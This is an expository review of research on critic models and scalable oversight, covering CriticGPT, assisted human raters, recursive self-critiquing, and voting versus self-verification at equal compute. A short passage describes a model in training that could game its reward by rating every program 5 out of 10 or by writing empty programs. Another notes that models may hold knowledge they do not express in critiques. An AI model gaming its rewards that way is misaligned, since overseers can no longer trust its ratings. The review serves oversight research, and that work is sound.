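A model might be able to tell that a summary is bad without being able to tell a person why. Saunders and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing three abilities: generating answers, discriminating between good and bad ones, and critiquing them. These have no common unit, so the researchers measured each by the quality of the answers it leads to:

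- Generation (G) is the average quality of a single sample.
- Discrimination (D) is the quality of the best of N samples according to the model's flaw score.
- Critiquing (C) is the quality of the best of N samples when the model criticises each one and a person rates how valid and serious the criticism is.

They mostly used two samples, which in the restaurant bill problem might be answers of $27 and $36. For D, the choice between them would depend on the model's own flaw scores. For C, a person would read "three people pay, not four" about the $27 and perhaps a complaint about layout for the $36, and would keep the $36 because the complaint is minor.

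If a perfect judge chose the better of two samples, its choice would win only 75 percent of comparisons with one of the two picked at random, counting ties as half, because the random pick is already the better sample half the time. With N samples the maximum is 1 − 1/(2N), or about 94 percent for eight.

Both D and C usually beat G, so the models could recognise some of their bad answers and point a person to some of the faults. For summaries, D also beat C, by about the same amount at every model size. The researchers concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they do not express as critiques. They also suggested another possible explanation, that a discriminator can use cues other than faults, such as the writing style of a careless labeler.

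C exceeded D on adding six-digit numbers and on a reading test. In those experiments, a program with the right answers checked each critique, so the model could offer a criticism it was unsure of and have the program confirm it. C therefore measures the model and its checker together.

In their work on CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues found further evidence that a model may be able to detect errors that its yes-or-no judgements miss. They trained discriminators to tell whether a program contained a planted bug, then selected the tenth of cases in which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong. Critic models still caught the bug in about 54 percent of these cases.

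### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

To make the planted bugs hard to find, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to test each one against an existing critic and to aim for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one based on their own note about the bug. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which they then used to train a GPT-4 model with RLHF.

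Contractors agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a known bug to refer to. This probably explains why critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed programs themselves. They took about 50 minutes per program and could run the code. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did, and other contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time. On natural errors in ChatGPT's code, the preferences were smaller:

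| First critique | Second critique | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT | contractor alone | 62.8% |
| contractor helped by CriticGPT | contractor alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT | ChatGPT | 62.7% |

Two of these figures round to 63 percent, which has led to some confusion. The paper's abstract uses the number to compare CriticGPT with people, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) uses it for CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT.

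The natural errors were ones that a rater had already caught, so this test provides little evidence about errors that people overlook. In another experiment that came closer to testing those, the researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, they asked a person to review the answer again using the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second rater without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference may come from selection, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem.

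CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than contractors did. Contractors who started from its critique deleted many of the comments and occasionally added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false reports, though still more than reviews by contractors working alone.

### Searching over 28 critiques

A critic that lists more problems catches more real bugs and also raises more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance with a search at inference time. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the program. The search forces it to open a quotation, so it has to choose some part of the code to criticise, and then works as follows:

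1. The critic writes four versions of its first comment, and the reward model keeps the best two.
2. The search forces a new quotation at the end of each survivor, and the critic continues each in four ways. The reward model again keeps two of the eight.
3. The second step repeats twice more, for a total of 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
4. The search returns the critique with the highest total of its reward-model score and a bonus for each quotation.

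Changing the bonus added to a critique's score for each comment makes the critic more or less cautious without retraining. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 2.0 and one with five comments scores 1.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. Ordinary ChatGPT became more thorough with the same search but still raised more false alarms than CriticGPT. The researchers did not know which balance between thoroughness and false alarms would make human ratings most useful for training.

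McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes and compared them with ChatGPT models of the same sizes. By a simple extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to miss as few planted bugs as CriticGPT. This is the paper's best-known figure about computation, and it measures the value of training on critiques, because the CriticGPT in this comparison had gone through reinforcement learning but wrote a single critique without searching. The paper gives no such figure for the 28 samples used in the search.

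It also applies only to planted bugs, which made up most of the critic's training data. On natural errors, the critic without search could be less thorough than ChatGPT, partly because it had learned to make fewer claims, but the search compensated for this.

One failed experiment suggests that a critic needs more computation when the writer has used more. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two programs for a difficult competition problem, one right and one wrong, and asked them to pick the right one within 20 minutes without running code. An early critic, which wrote one critique per program and did not search, did not help them significantly. The researchers had needed many samples from ChatGPT to find these pairs, and they suspected that one critique used too little computation to expose errors that had taken so much to produce. They did not test whether more computation would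 have been enough.

### Assisted raters in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have mostly shown raters an AI system's evidence or suggested answers rather than a list of faults. They still test whether people can use a machine's judgement without adopting its mistakes, as critic models assume.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people check the accuracy of sentences written by the Gemini chatbot. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used knowledge, reading and deception questions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers. The table shows the raters' accuracy with and without help. The first two rows cover only questions on which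 the AI was unsure.

| Help given | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: search results and quotations | 69.3% → 73.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% |
| Xu and colleagues: two likely answers with reasons | 28.4% → 38.3% | up 5.3 points |
| Shi and colleagues: three likely answers with reasons | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Shi and colleagues: subtasks with suggested answers | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

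The last column matters most for oversight, because a rater who is right only when the AI is right adds nothing. The two increases in that column are too small to be statistically reliable. The two decreases are large, but they don't show up in the overall averages because help also raised accuracy where the AI was right. Shi and colleagues found that raters who picked from the list rarely chose the right answer when it was on the list but wasn't the AI's first choice. On a test of detecting lies, they chose it 11 percent of the time, even though the list was in random order. The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of the decline.

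Raters' accuracy depends heavily on which information they see. In the fact-checking experiments, showing them the AI's reasoning together with its verdict made them less accurate when the verdict was wrong. Search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues got their best result by having the AI check each sentence 50 times and take a vote, with people deciding the cases in which no more than 62 percent of the checks agreed. This combination was right 91.3 percent of the time when people saw quotations, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone. After more practice, the raters no longer benefited from the quotations, and the AI's full output made them less accurate.

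A critic model can also select which items people check. In *ACT as Human* (2025), GPT-4o answered questions about medical images with 69.85 percent accuracy, and people could correct only about 30 percent of its answers. Accuracy rose to 78.9 percent when these answers were chosen at random, and to 86.9 percent when GPT-4o chose them by criticizing its own answers. With five other models as critics, accuracy was between 85.7 and 87.9 percent, so GPT-4o was about as good at finding its own errors on this task as most of the other models were.

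Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, asked whether judging a critique is easier than writing one. They began with 32 people and 64 questions from each of several Chinese exams. Some people answered the questions, others compared two of the answers, and others compared two of those comparisons. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3 percent for direct answers to 82.5 percent after the first comparison and 90.6 percent after the second. But the last figure draws on the work of five people, and a simple vote among five direct answers scored 81.8 percent, so pooling more work accounts for almost two thirds of the gain. On visual puzzles, the vote came within two percentage points of the full procedure.

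They then replaced everyone but the final judge with a model. On an English exam that was too hard for most of the participants, people scored 34.4 percent alone and the model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 65.6 percent. People scored 67.2 percent after reading the model's answers, 64.1 percent after reading its critiques, and 71.9 percent after reading its critiques of critiques. The model itself scored 68.0 percent at that last stage, about four points below the people. The percentages are consistent with a test of 64 questions, so that lead is two or three questions. These results show that people can follow a stronger model's analysis, but they are weak evidence that people improve on it.

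People can also miss a critic's own mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They rejected 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they often left their own ratings unchanged.

Running several critics finds more errors than running one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) had AI systems search for 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93. The seven errors that all of them missed were deletions of information, which leave no sentence for a critic to quote. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also accumulate across systems, and a person would have to sort them out.

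### Why helping a rater says little about capability

A critic model can help raters even if it only points out problems they could have found themselves. Saunders and colleagues told their labelers not to read more than necessary, and McAleese and colleagues thought contractors lost to CriticGPT mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. In both cases, the model's advantage may largely have been its thoroughness. That is valuable for oversight, but it does not mean that the same model could use its critiques to write a better answer.

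A study can also underestimate a critic. If raters ignore a correct criticism or trust a wrong one, the study will show little benefit even though the critic has found the error. A program that acted on the same criticism might do better than the rater. The experts who disagreed with the AI judge but kept their own ratings show that people can notice an error without that changing the final result.

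Neither OpenAI study compared an assistant trained on ratings made with critiques to one trained on ordinary ratings. McAleese and colleagues considered this the ideal test but too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better assistant. They also noted that critics might introduce consistent biases into the ratings, which training would then reinforce.

### From assisting a rater to replacing one

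A rater who receives a critique has to decide whether it is right and how much it matters. Once a model can make that decision, a program can use critiques without a rater. It can sample several answers and return the one with the least serious criticism, give the criticism back to the model for a rewrite, or lower the reward of the criticised answer during training. In the bill example, the program could use the critique "three people pay, not four" to reject the answer of $27, have the model correct it, or penalise it in training.

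In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had a model rewrite summaries using its own critiques. The model also gave each critique a helpfulness score, which imitated labelers' judgement of whether the critique was valid. When the researchers selected summaries using this score instead of human ratings, the results were noisy but about as good.

In a further test, the model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones, using the highest helpfulness score among the critiques it sampled for each summary. Sampling more critiques improved accuracy, but accuracy appeared to be levelling off below what the model achieved with a plain flaw score and no written critique, a method that also took less computation.

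Wen and colleagues also found little benefit when models took every role in their procedure. Qwen2.5-14B chose correctly 55.5 percent of the time when given one right and one wrong answer, but reached the right answer only 1.1 percent of the time when given two wrong ones. These models mostly followed what they had read, whereas a person in the final role could draw on independent knowledge.

By 2025, OpenAI was using critic models both to assist programmers and to check code without them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to CriticGPT that reviews proposed changes to software and can read the whole codebase and run the code. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments, often with the help of the coding model Codex. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000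 changes a day from outside OpenAI. OpenAI also uses automated checks to find errors while training its coding models, when no programmer reads the result.

Human readers and training call for different critics. For a human reader, Trębacz and colleagues estimate the value of a comment as the chance that it is right times the loss it prevents, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the loss from a false alarm. Suppose a real bug would waste two hours, checking a comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 30. A comment with a 60 percent chance of being right is then worth 72 − 15 − 12 = 45 minutes. At 20 percent, it is worth 24 − 15 − 24 = −15 minutes, so the critic should not report it. During training, no one spends time checking comments, which removes one of the main limits on how much criticism is worth generating, so a critic can report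 far more doubtful problems.

Trębacz and colleagues also varied how much computation the reviewer could use. Even with a small fraction of the tokens Codex had used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the known serious problems. More computation mainly reduced false alarms. Limiting computation reduced performance more on code written by Codex than on code written by people, perhaps because the reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model. The test counted only problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, so it excluded any new problems that a longer review might have found.

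## Comparisons of the methods at equal compute

A vote over forty answers takes about forty times as much computation as a single answer, so doing better than a single answer doesn't show that voting is the best use of that computation. The same applies to checking and revising. Two earlier comparisons at equal compute did not favor the more elaborate methods. Huang and colleagues found that debate between models did worse than a vote over the same number of responses, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear advantage for critiques over generating more summaries.

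### Calls, tokens and operations

Suppose a model writes ten solutions to the restaurant bill and checks each one four times. If a solution takes 500 tokens and a check takes 1,000, the model writes 45,000 tokens in 50 calls. For a fair comparison, a vote would get 10 answers if researchers match the number of solutions, 50 if they match calls and 90 if they match tokens. A method can beat a vote over 10 answers but lose to one over 90.

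Tokens are a reasonable unit of compute when a method uses only one model. If a larger model checks the output, researchers need to count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications. A token from a model with 70 billion parameters takes about ten times as many operations as one from a model with 7 billion. Reading prompts also takes operations, which adds to the compute that revision uses.

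Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a formula for a model that checks its own solutions. If S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks on each and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution, the total cost, measured in solutions, is

S(1 + λV)

In the example above, this is 10 × (1 + 2 × 4) = 90.

Which method looks more efficient can depend on how compute is measured. Singhi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason about a solution in writing before judging whether it was correct. With 32 checks per solution, this method matched voting on MATH with a quarter as many solutions, which makes checking look four times as efficient. But they allowed each check to be twice as long as a solution, so generating and checking one solution took as much compute as generating 65 solutions for voting. When they counted all the computation,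 voting was more accurate at low compute, and checking needed eight times as much compute to match it.

### Two studies from the summer of 2024

In July 2024, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues published *Large Language Monkeys*, which measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Coverage often kept rising throughout that range. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real faults in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt per fault. With 250 attempts, it fixed 56 percent at least once, compared with 43 percent for the best single-attempt system of the time. Software tests could identify the successful attempts. On mathematics problems without such a check, the results of selecting answers by voting or with reward models stopped improving after a few hundred samples.

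A month later, Snell, Lee and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between fresh attempts and revisions, in work that is also a chapter of Snell's thesis, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026). They trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers, and trained a verifier to score each step of a solution. With 128 answers per question, revising the previous answer each time worked best on easy questions, while a mixture of fresh attempts and revisions worked best on hard ones. This is probably because a first attempt at a hard question more often takes an approach that revision cannot fix.

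The system could beat best-of-N with a quarter of the samples, for example 64 instead of 256, by choosing the mixture according to difficulty. Estimating difficulty from the verifier's scores gave nearly the same results as estimating it from the right answers, so a system in use would not need to know the answers. However, the budgets did not count the samples used to estimate difficulty, so the saving in practice would be smaller.

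They also used the verifier to steer solutions as the model wrote them, keeping the most promising steps and continuing from those. Steering beat best-of-N at low budgets but fell behind at high ones. As the budget grew, steering showed signs of getting worse on easy questions but stayed ahead of best-of-N on questions of medium difficulty.

The study's best-known comparison was with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. A larger model costs more to train and more to run, so the fair budget for the smaller one depends on how much people will use it. Let R be the number of tokens the model will write in use, divided by the number it was trained on. With six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each token in use, equal total compute lets the smaller model write

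14 + 39/R

times as many tokens per question as the larger one. That is about 400 times as many if R is 0.1, 53 times if R is 1 and 18 times if R is 10. The smaller model with extra inference generally did better on easy questions or when R was low. The larger model did better on hard questions or when R was high. A company with a popular chatbot is in the second position, at least for its hard questions.

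### Two hundred solutions, fifty checks each

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested how well an ordinary model could perform by checking its own answers without being trained to do so. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each question at a temperature of 1.5 and checked each solution 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors and gave a yes-or-no verdict. Each solution's score was its share of "yes" verdicts.

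If the three leading solutions scored within 5 percent of one another and disagreed on the answer, the model compared them in pairs. It found the points where two solutions diverged and decided which was right at each. It repeated every comparison 100 times, and the final answer came from the solution that won the most pairings.

The table shows how many questions each method got right. The AIME questions come from one 2024 exam, and LiveBench is a collection of recent test questions. Flash is a smaller model that costs about a twentieth as much to run as Pro.

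| Method | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench mathematics (200) | LiveBench reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote over 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote over 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Self-verification, no paired comparisons | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Self-verification with paired comparisons | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| Pro's solutions, checked by Flash | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |

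One AIME problem is to count the triples of non-negative integers that add up to 300 and satisfy a second equation. Only one of the 200 solutions reached the right answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1, so 1 won the vote. In the checks, the right solution scored 98 percent, the best wrong answer scored 76 percent, and no solution with the answer 1 scored above 36 percent.

Paired comparisons helped most where the checks were too lenient. On MATH, the top three solutions had an average score of nearly 90 percent, so the scores hardly separated them. Self-verification did slightly worse than voting there without comparisons, and better with them. Zhao and colleagues explain this by a known weakness of language models, which often overlook an error in a long text but can recognise it when told where to look. A disagreement between two solutions shows the checker where to look. If one solution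 to the restaurant bill divides by three and another by four, the checker only has to reread how many people are paying.

Sampling more solutions also made the checking more accurate, which is surprising because each extra wrong solution gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues looked only at questions with at least one correct solution, and accuracy on these still rose with the number of solutions. Correct solutions vary in quality, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one argued clearly enough to pass nearly every check.

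The main comparison was far from equal in compute. The 10,000 checks on an AIME question took about 130 million tokens, which would have cost roughly $650 at public prices. The same number of tokens would cover about 16,000 solutions at the experiment's limit of 8,192 tokens per response. But more votes would probably not have helped, because on AIME a vote over 10,000 solutions was no more accurate than a vote over 50.

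The last row of the table gives a fairer test because using Flash as the checker reduced the total compute to about that of a 500-sample vote. There, checking did much better than voting on AIME and LiveBench reasoning, about as well on LiveBench mathematics and slightly worse on MATH. All these figures come from single runs, and the LiveBench reasoning result is stronger evidence than the AIME result, which rests on 15 problems.

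### When to buy another solution and when to buy another check

Singhi and colleagues varied both quantities across a wide range of budgets. The table gives compute relative to what voting needed to reach either the same accuracy or its own best accuracy. The smaller Llama and Qwen2.5 models were trained to check solutions, while the other two were only instructed to.

| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
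|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | almost double | 256 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA Diamond | – | 2.5% | 256 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

For every model and test, voting was more accurate at low budgets, and checking pulled ahead only after voting's accuracy levelled off (at about 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH). Some of the gains from checking are too small to mean much, such as the 2.5 percent on GPQA, which is one or two of the test's 64 questions. The gain was much larger on hard problems, up to 30 percent in relative terms on the most difficult level of MATH.

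This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' results better than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Zhao and colleagues started at 200 solutions per question, by which point voting had already stopped improving, and their largest proportional gain was on the hardest test. Voting is therefore the better choice for a developer who can generate twenty answers per question, while checking is better for one who can generate thousands, especially if the questions are hard and the right answer is often in the minority.

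Once checking is worthwhile, the compute budget has to be split between generating solutions and checking them. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew as the 0.57 power of the budget and the best number of checks per solution as the 0.39 power. A budget ten times as large is therefore best spent on about 3.7 times as many solutions, with about 2.5 times as many checks for each.

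The quality of the checks also mattered. To reach a given accuracy, the small model trained to check needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model given only instructions. Checking should therefore overtake voting with less compute as models get better at checking.

### Which model should do the checking

Lu and colleagues found checks by an unrelated model more valuable than self-checks. They also tested whether their measure of a verifier's value predicts real improvements. In each of 144 solver-verifier pairings, the solver kept answering until the verifier accepted an answer, up to ten times. The predictions fitted the results better with ten attempts than with three, as expected for a measure that describes unlimited attempts.

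Stronger models did not gain more from checking their own answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves or their own family more often, and wrong answers from other families slightly less often. Similarly, reasoning training raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 models by an average of 35.4 points and made them more useful for checking other families' answers, but reduced their gains from checking their own.

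These results are of little use for comparing methods at equal compute, because the measure leaves out the compute used for checking. The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so the largest used about 144 times as many operations per token as the smallest. When a strong model checks a weak one, the strong model could instead answer the question itself, which Ma and Zhang found hard to beat. Lu and colleagues' findings are most useful for choosing between two checkers that use similar amounts of compute.

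### Comparing solutions in pairs

Zhao and colleagues used paired comparisons only to separate top-scoring answers with close scores. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them for all its checking, mainly of computer programs, where a vote is rarely possible. A model that rates programs one at a time tends to give too many of them full marks. On one problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct rated 12 of its 16 programs 10/10 and chose one that was too slow to pass the tests. When it compared the programs in pairs, it chose one with a faster algorithm.

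Sixteen programs make 120 pairs, so comparing them all would take a lot of compute. The system first gives every program a minimum number of comparisons. It then matches programs with similar records, as organisers do in a Swiss-system chess tournament, because those comparisons are the most informative. In each comparison, the model rates both programs from 1 to 10, and the result counts in proportion to the difference between the ratings. Suppose a program wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 5 to 6. Its win has a weight of 6/9 and its loss a weight of 1/9, so its score is 6/7, or 0.86, instead of the 0.5 that a plain count of wins would give.

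With 64 calls per problem, including the calls that wrote the programs, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45 percent on three coding benchmarks with paired comparisons and about 33 percent with separate ratings. The larger GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.3 percent on a recent set of programming problems with 16 programs and 48 comparisons, and 72.5 percent when the system picked the pairs at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight repairs for each fault in SWE-bench Lite, which uses real software. The selected repair worked in 33.3 percent of cases with paired comparisons, 28.3 percent with separate ratings and 26.3 percent when the system took the first repair.

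Singh and colleagues measured compute by the number of calls, which somewhat favours their method because each comparison reads two programs. This advantage is probably too small to explain a 12-point difference. The result is about how to use the compute set aside for checking, and does not settle whether checking beats voting where both are possible.

Some models are also poor at comparing solutions. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult pairs of right and wrong solutions from their experiments and asked other models to tell them apart. Guessing would succeed 50 percent of the time. GPT-4o succeeded 43.2 percent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56.1 percent, and the reasoning model o1-preview 84.5 percent.

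### Revising a solution or starting a new one

Revision has had the weakest results at equal compute, although it can look better when methods are compared at equal numbers of solutions. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models write eight solutions, put each through four rounds of continuation, criticism and correction, and then vote. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this method averaged 44.6 percent on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.0 percent for a plain vote over eight solutions. But it took 104 calls per question instead of 8, and about 2,600 trillion more operations. They state that this was not an equal-budget comparison.

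Two months later, in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, much the same team (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) gave each method the same number of operations, counting everything, including prompt reading and unfinished answers. With 200 trillion operations per question, a plain vote among Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers scored 83.2 percent on MATH-500. The earlier paper's refined answers had scored 81.6 percent with the same model. Differences in prompts and in how the answers were read could account for a gap that small, but the extra computation on refinement gave no visible advantage.

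The newer method is designed to stop revising a solution once further revision would not change it. It starts with four solutions and tells the model to correct any errors in each one, or to copy it exactly if there are none. The model revises at temperature 0, so if it reproduces a solution word for word, further rounds would do the same. The system then keeps that solution's answer as a vote and uses the remaining budget to start a new solution. About half of the first revisions changed nothing.

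With 800 trillion operations per question, this method and plain voting both scored 84.6 percent on MATH-500 and were also level on two other competition tests. Voting was ahead by 2.3 points on a set of olympiad problems and by 7.3 points (about two of the 30 problems) on AIME 2025. Revision used so much of the budget that the method collected about 15 votes per MATH-500 question, compared with 93 for plain voting. The revisions roughly made up for the missing votes on some tests but not others.

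Revision can correct a mistake that most samples share. In one problem, the model had to name the curve described by (x/2 − 3)² + y² = 10. Plain voting chose "circle" over the correct "ellipse" by 34 votes to 27. With revision, "ellipse" won by 13 to 5. One solution had correctly derived an ellipse but called it a circle in its last lines, and the model identified the contradiction on its third revision.

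Other ways of revising did worse. Adding a separate written critique before each correction lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.5 points. Repeatedly continuing the same four solutions at a higher temperature lowered accuracy from 79.3 to 59.0 percent as the budget grew from 200 to 800 trillion operations, because the model changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than it fixed wrong ones.

That balance of repaired and spoiled answers largely predicted which method won across models and tests. When repairs were clearly more common, revision beat voting by an average of 1.3 points. When spoiled answers were more common, voting won by an average of 8.7 points. On LiveBench's logic puzzles, voting won for all five models tested, by up to 20.4 points. Revision's largest gains over voting, 7 to 14.5 points, came in two tests of Google's Gemma 4, but mainly because revision added the marked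 final answer that most of the original solutions lacked.

Measuring time instead of operations changes the result again. A model can check existing text in a single pass instead of token by token, so revising a solution is quick where the model keeps the draft's wording. On one GPU, with equal operations and the same accuracy, the revision method took a median of 78.5 seconds per question and voting took 176.5 seconds. When the researchers instead limited the number of consecutive passes through the model, the two methods again had the same accuracy on MATH-500, but voting used less than half as many operations. Revision's time advantage also depends on the equipment, because only a few answers were generated at once for voting in these tests.

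## Experiments that train a model to check itself

Revision beats voting only when a model corrects more answers than it makes wrong, and training can change that ratio. A model that learns to judge its own work can check it while writing, so no separate program has to organise the checking. The extra computation then goes into a longer answer.

Researchers have trained models to check themselves in three ways. Some used votes or critiques to select better answers, then trained the model to imitate those answers. Others trained a verifier to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A third group used reinforcement learning and rewarded the model either for correcting itself or only for reaching the right final answer.

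### Training on answers that a critique or a vote selected

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used critiques to make a chatbot less harmful. They gave a model requests meant to elicit harmful replies, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model replied, criticised its reply against a written principle, and rewrote it. After several rounds of criticism and rewriting, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten replies so that it learned to give such replies straight away. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of replies using the principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness in RLHF.

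Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they rewrote the reply without criticising it first. Critiquing probably made little difference because nearly every request invited a harmful reply, so a more cautious one was usually better. The model therefore seldom had to decide whether its first reply was at fault, whereas a model revising arithmetic has to decide this every time.

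Huang, Gu and colleagues at Google took a similar approach with votes in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022). They had PaLM write 32 chains of thought for each practice question and fine-tuned it on the chains that reached the most common answer, without using the correct answers. PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K with a single chain rose from 56.5 to 73.5 percent, almost as high as the 74.4 percent it had reached by voting before the fine-tuning. Training had built most of the benefit of voting into the model's parameters, so users could get it by generating only one answer. Voting with the fine-tuned model raised accuracy further, to 82.1 percent.

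This kind of training also passes on the vote's mistakes. If PaLM usually divided the restaurant bill by four, the selected chains would teach it to do so more consistently. Learning to produce the answers that won is also different from learning to tell whether an answer is right.

### Verifiers that write before they decide

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier scores a solution using the same amount of computation per token whether the mistake is obvious or subtle. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers to reason through a solution in words before answering "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The score is the probability of "Yes". Because the written reasoning differs from one run to the next, they sampled 32 judgements of each solution and averaged the scores.

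In one GSM8K problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20 percent off for buying both. One solution treated $10 as the full price of the pair, so it calculated a discounted price of $8 instead of $16. An ordinary scoring verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The verifier that writes out its reasoning recalculated the price, found the discrepancy and gave the solution 0.0015.

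The researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro write the training judgements. Keeping only those with the right verdict was not enough, because guessing "Yes" or "No" is right half the time, whatever the reasoning. They therefore showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote, which made errors easier to find, and left the reference out when they trained the verifier.

On GSM8K, a 9-billion-parameter verifier raised the share of problems that Gemini solved from 73 to 93.4 percent. It also helped on harder mathematics, although its training covered only grade-school problems. On MATH, the share rose from 28 to 44.6 percent. The table compares it with a scoring verifier on four other sets of questions, with 32 solutions to choose from:

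| Questions | One solution | Scoring verifier | Writing verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Writing helped more on the harder subjects, but the last two sets have only about 100 questions each, so the differences there amount to three or four questions.

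Using more inference-time compute to make more judgements per solution made the verifiers more accurate at all three sizes tested, and two judgements were already better than one at temperature 0. The small trained verifiers also beat the larger Gemini model, which had the same number of votes but no training for the task. On MATH, the writing verifier needed only 5 solutions to match the scoring verifier's result with 32, or 6.4 times fewer. But it probably used more computation, because it wrote 32 judgements for each solution, or 160 in all.

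Zhang and colleagues trained their verifiers to write solutions as well as check them, and each skill helped the other. Singh and colleagues found the same for programming when they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and compare pairs of them. Its single-attempt accuracy was 8.7 points higher on one benchmark, and almost 3 points higher on two others, than when they trained it only to write, even though comparisons took up half of its training samples and left fewer for writing.

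Rewarding one model for both writing and rating programs can go wrong, though. The model could rate every program 5 out of 10 to avoid being badly wrong, so Singh and colleagues gave no reward unless a rating was close to the truth. The model could also write empty programs, because these are easy to recognise as wrong, so the researchers left out pairs in which both programs were wrong.

### Why imitating corrections failed

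The obvious way to teach self-correction is to collect examples of it and train the model to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH before turning to rewards. The last two columns show the share of all problems on which the second attempt repaired or spoiled the first:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Spoiled |
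|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitating wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
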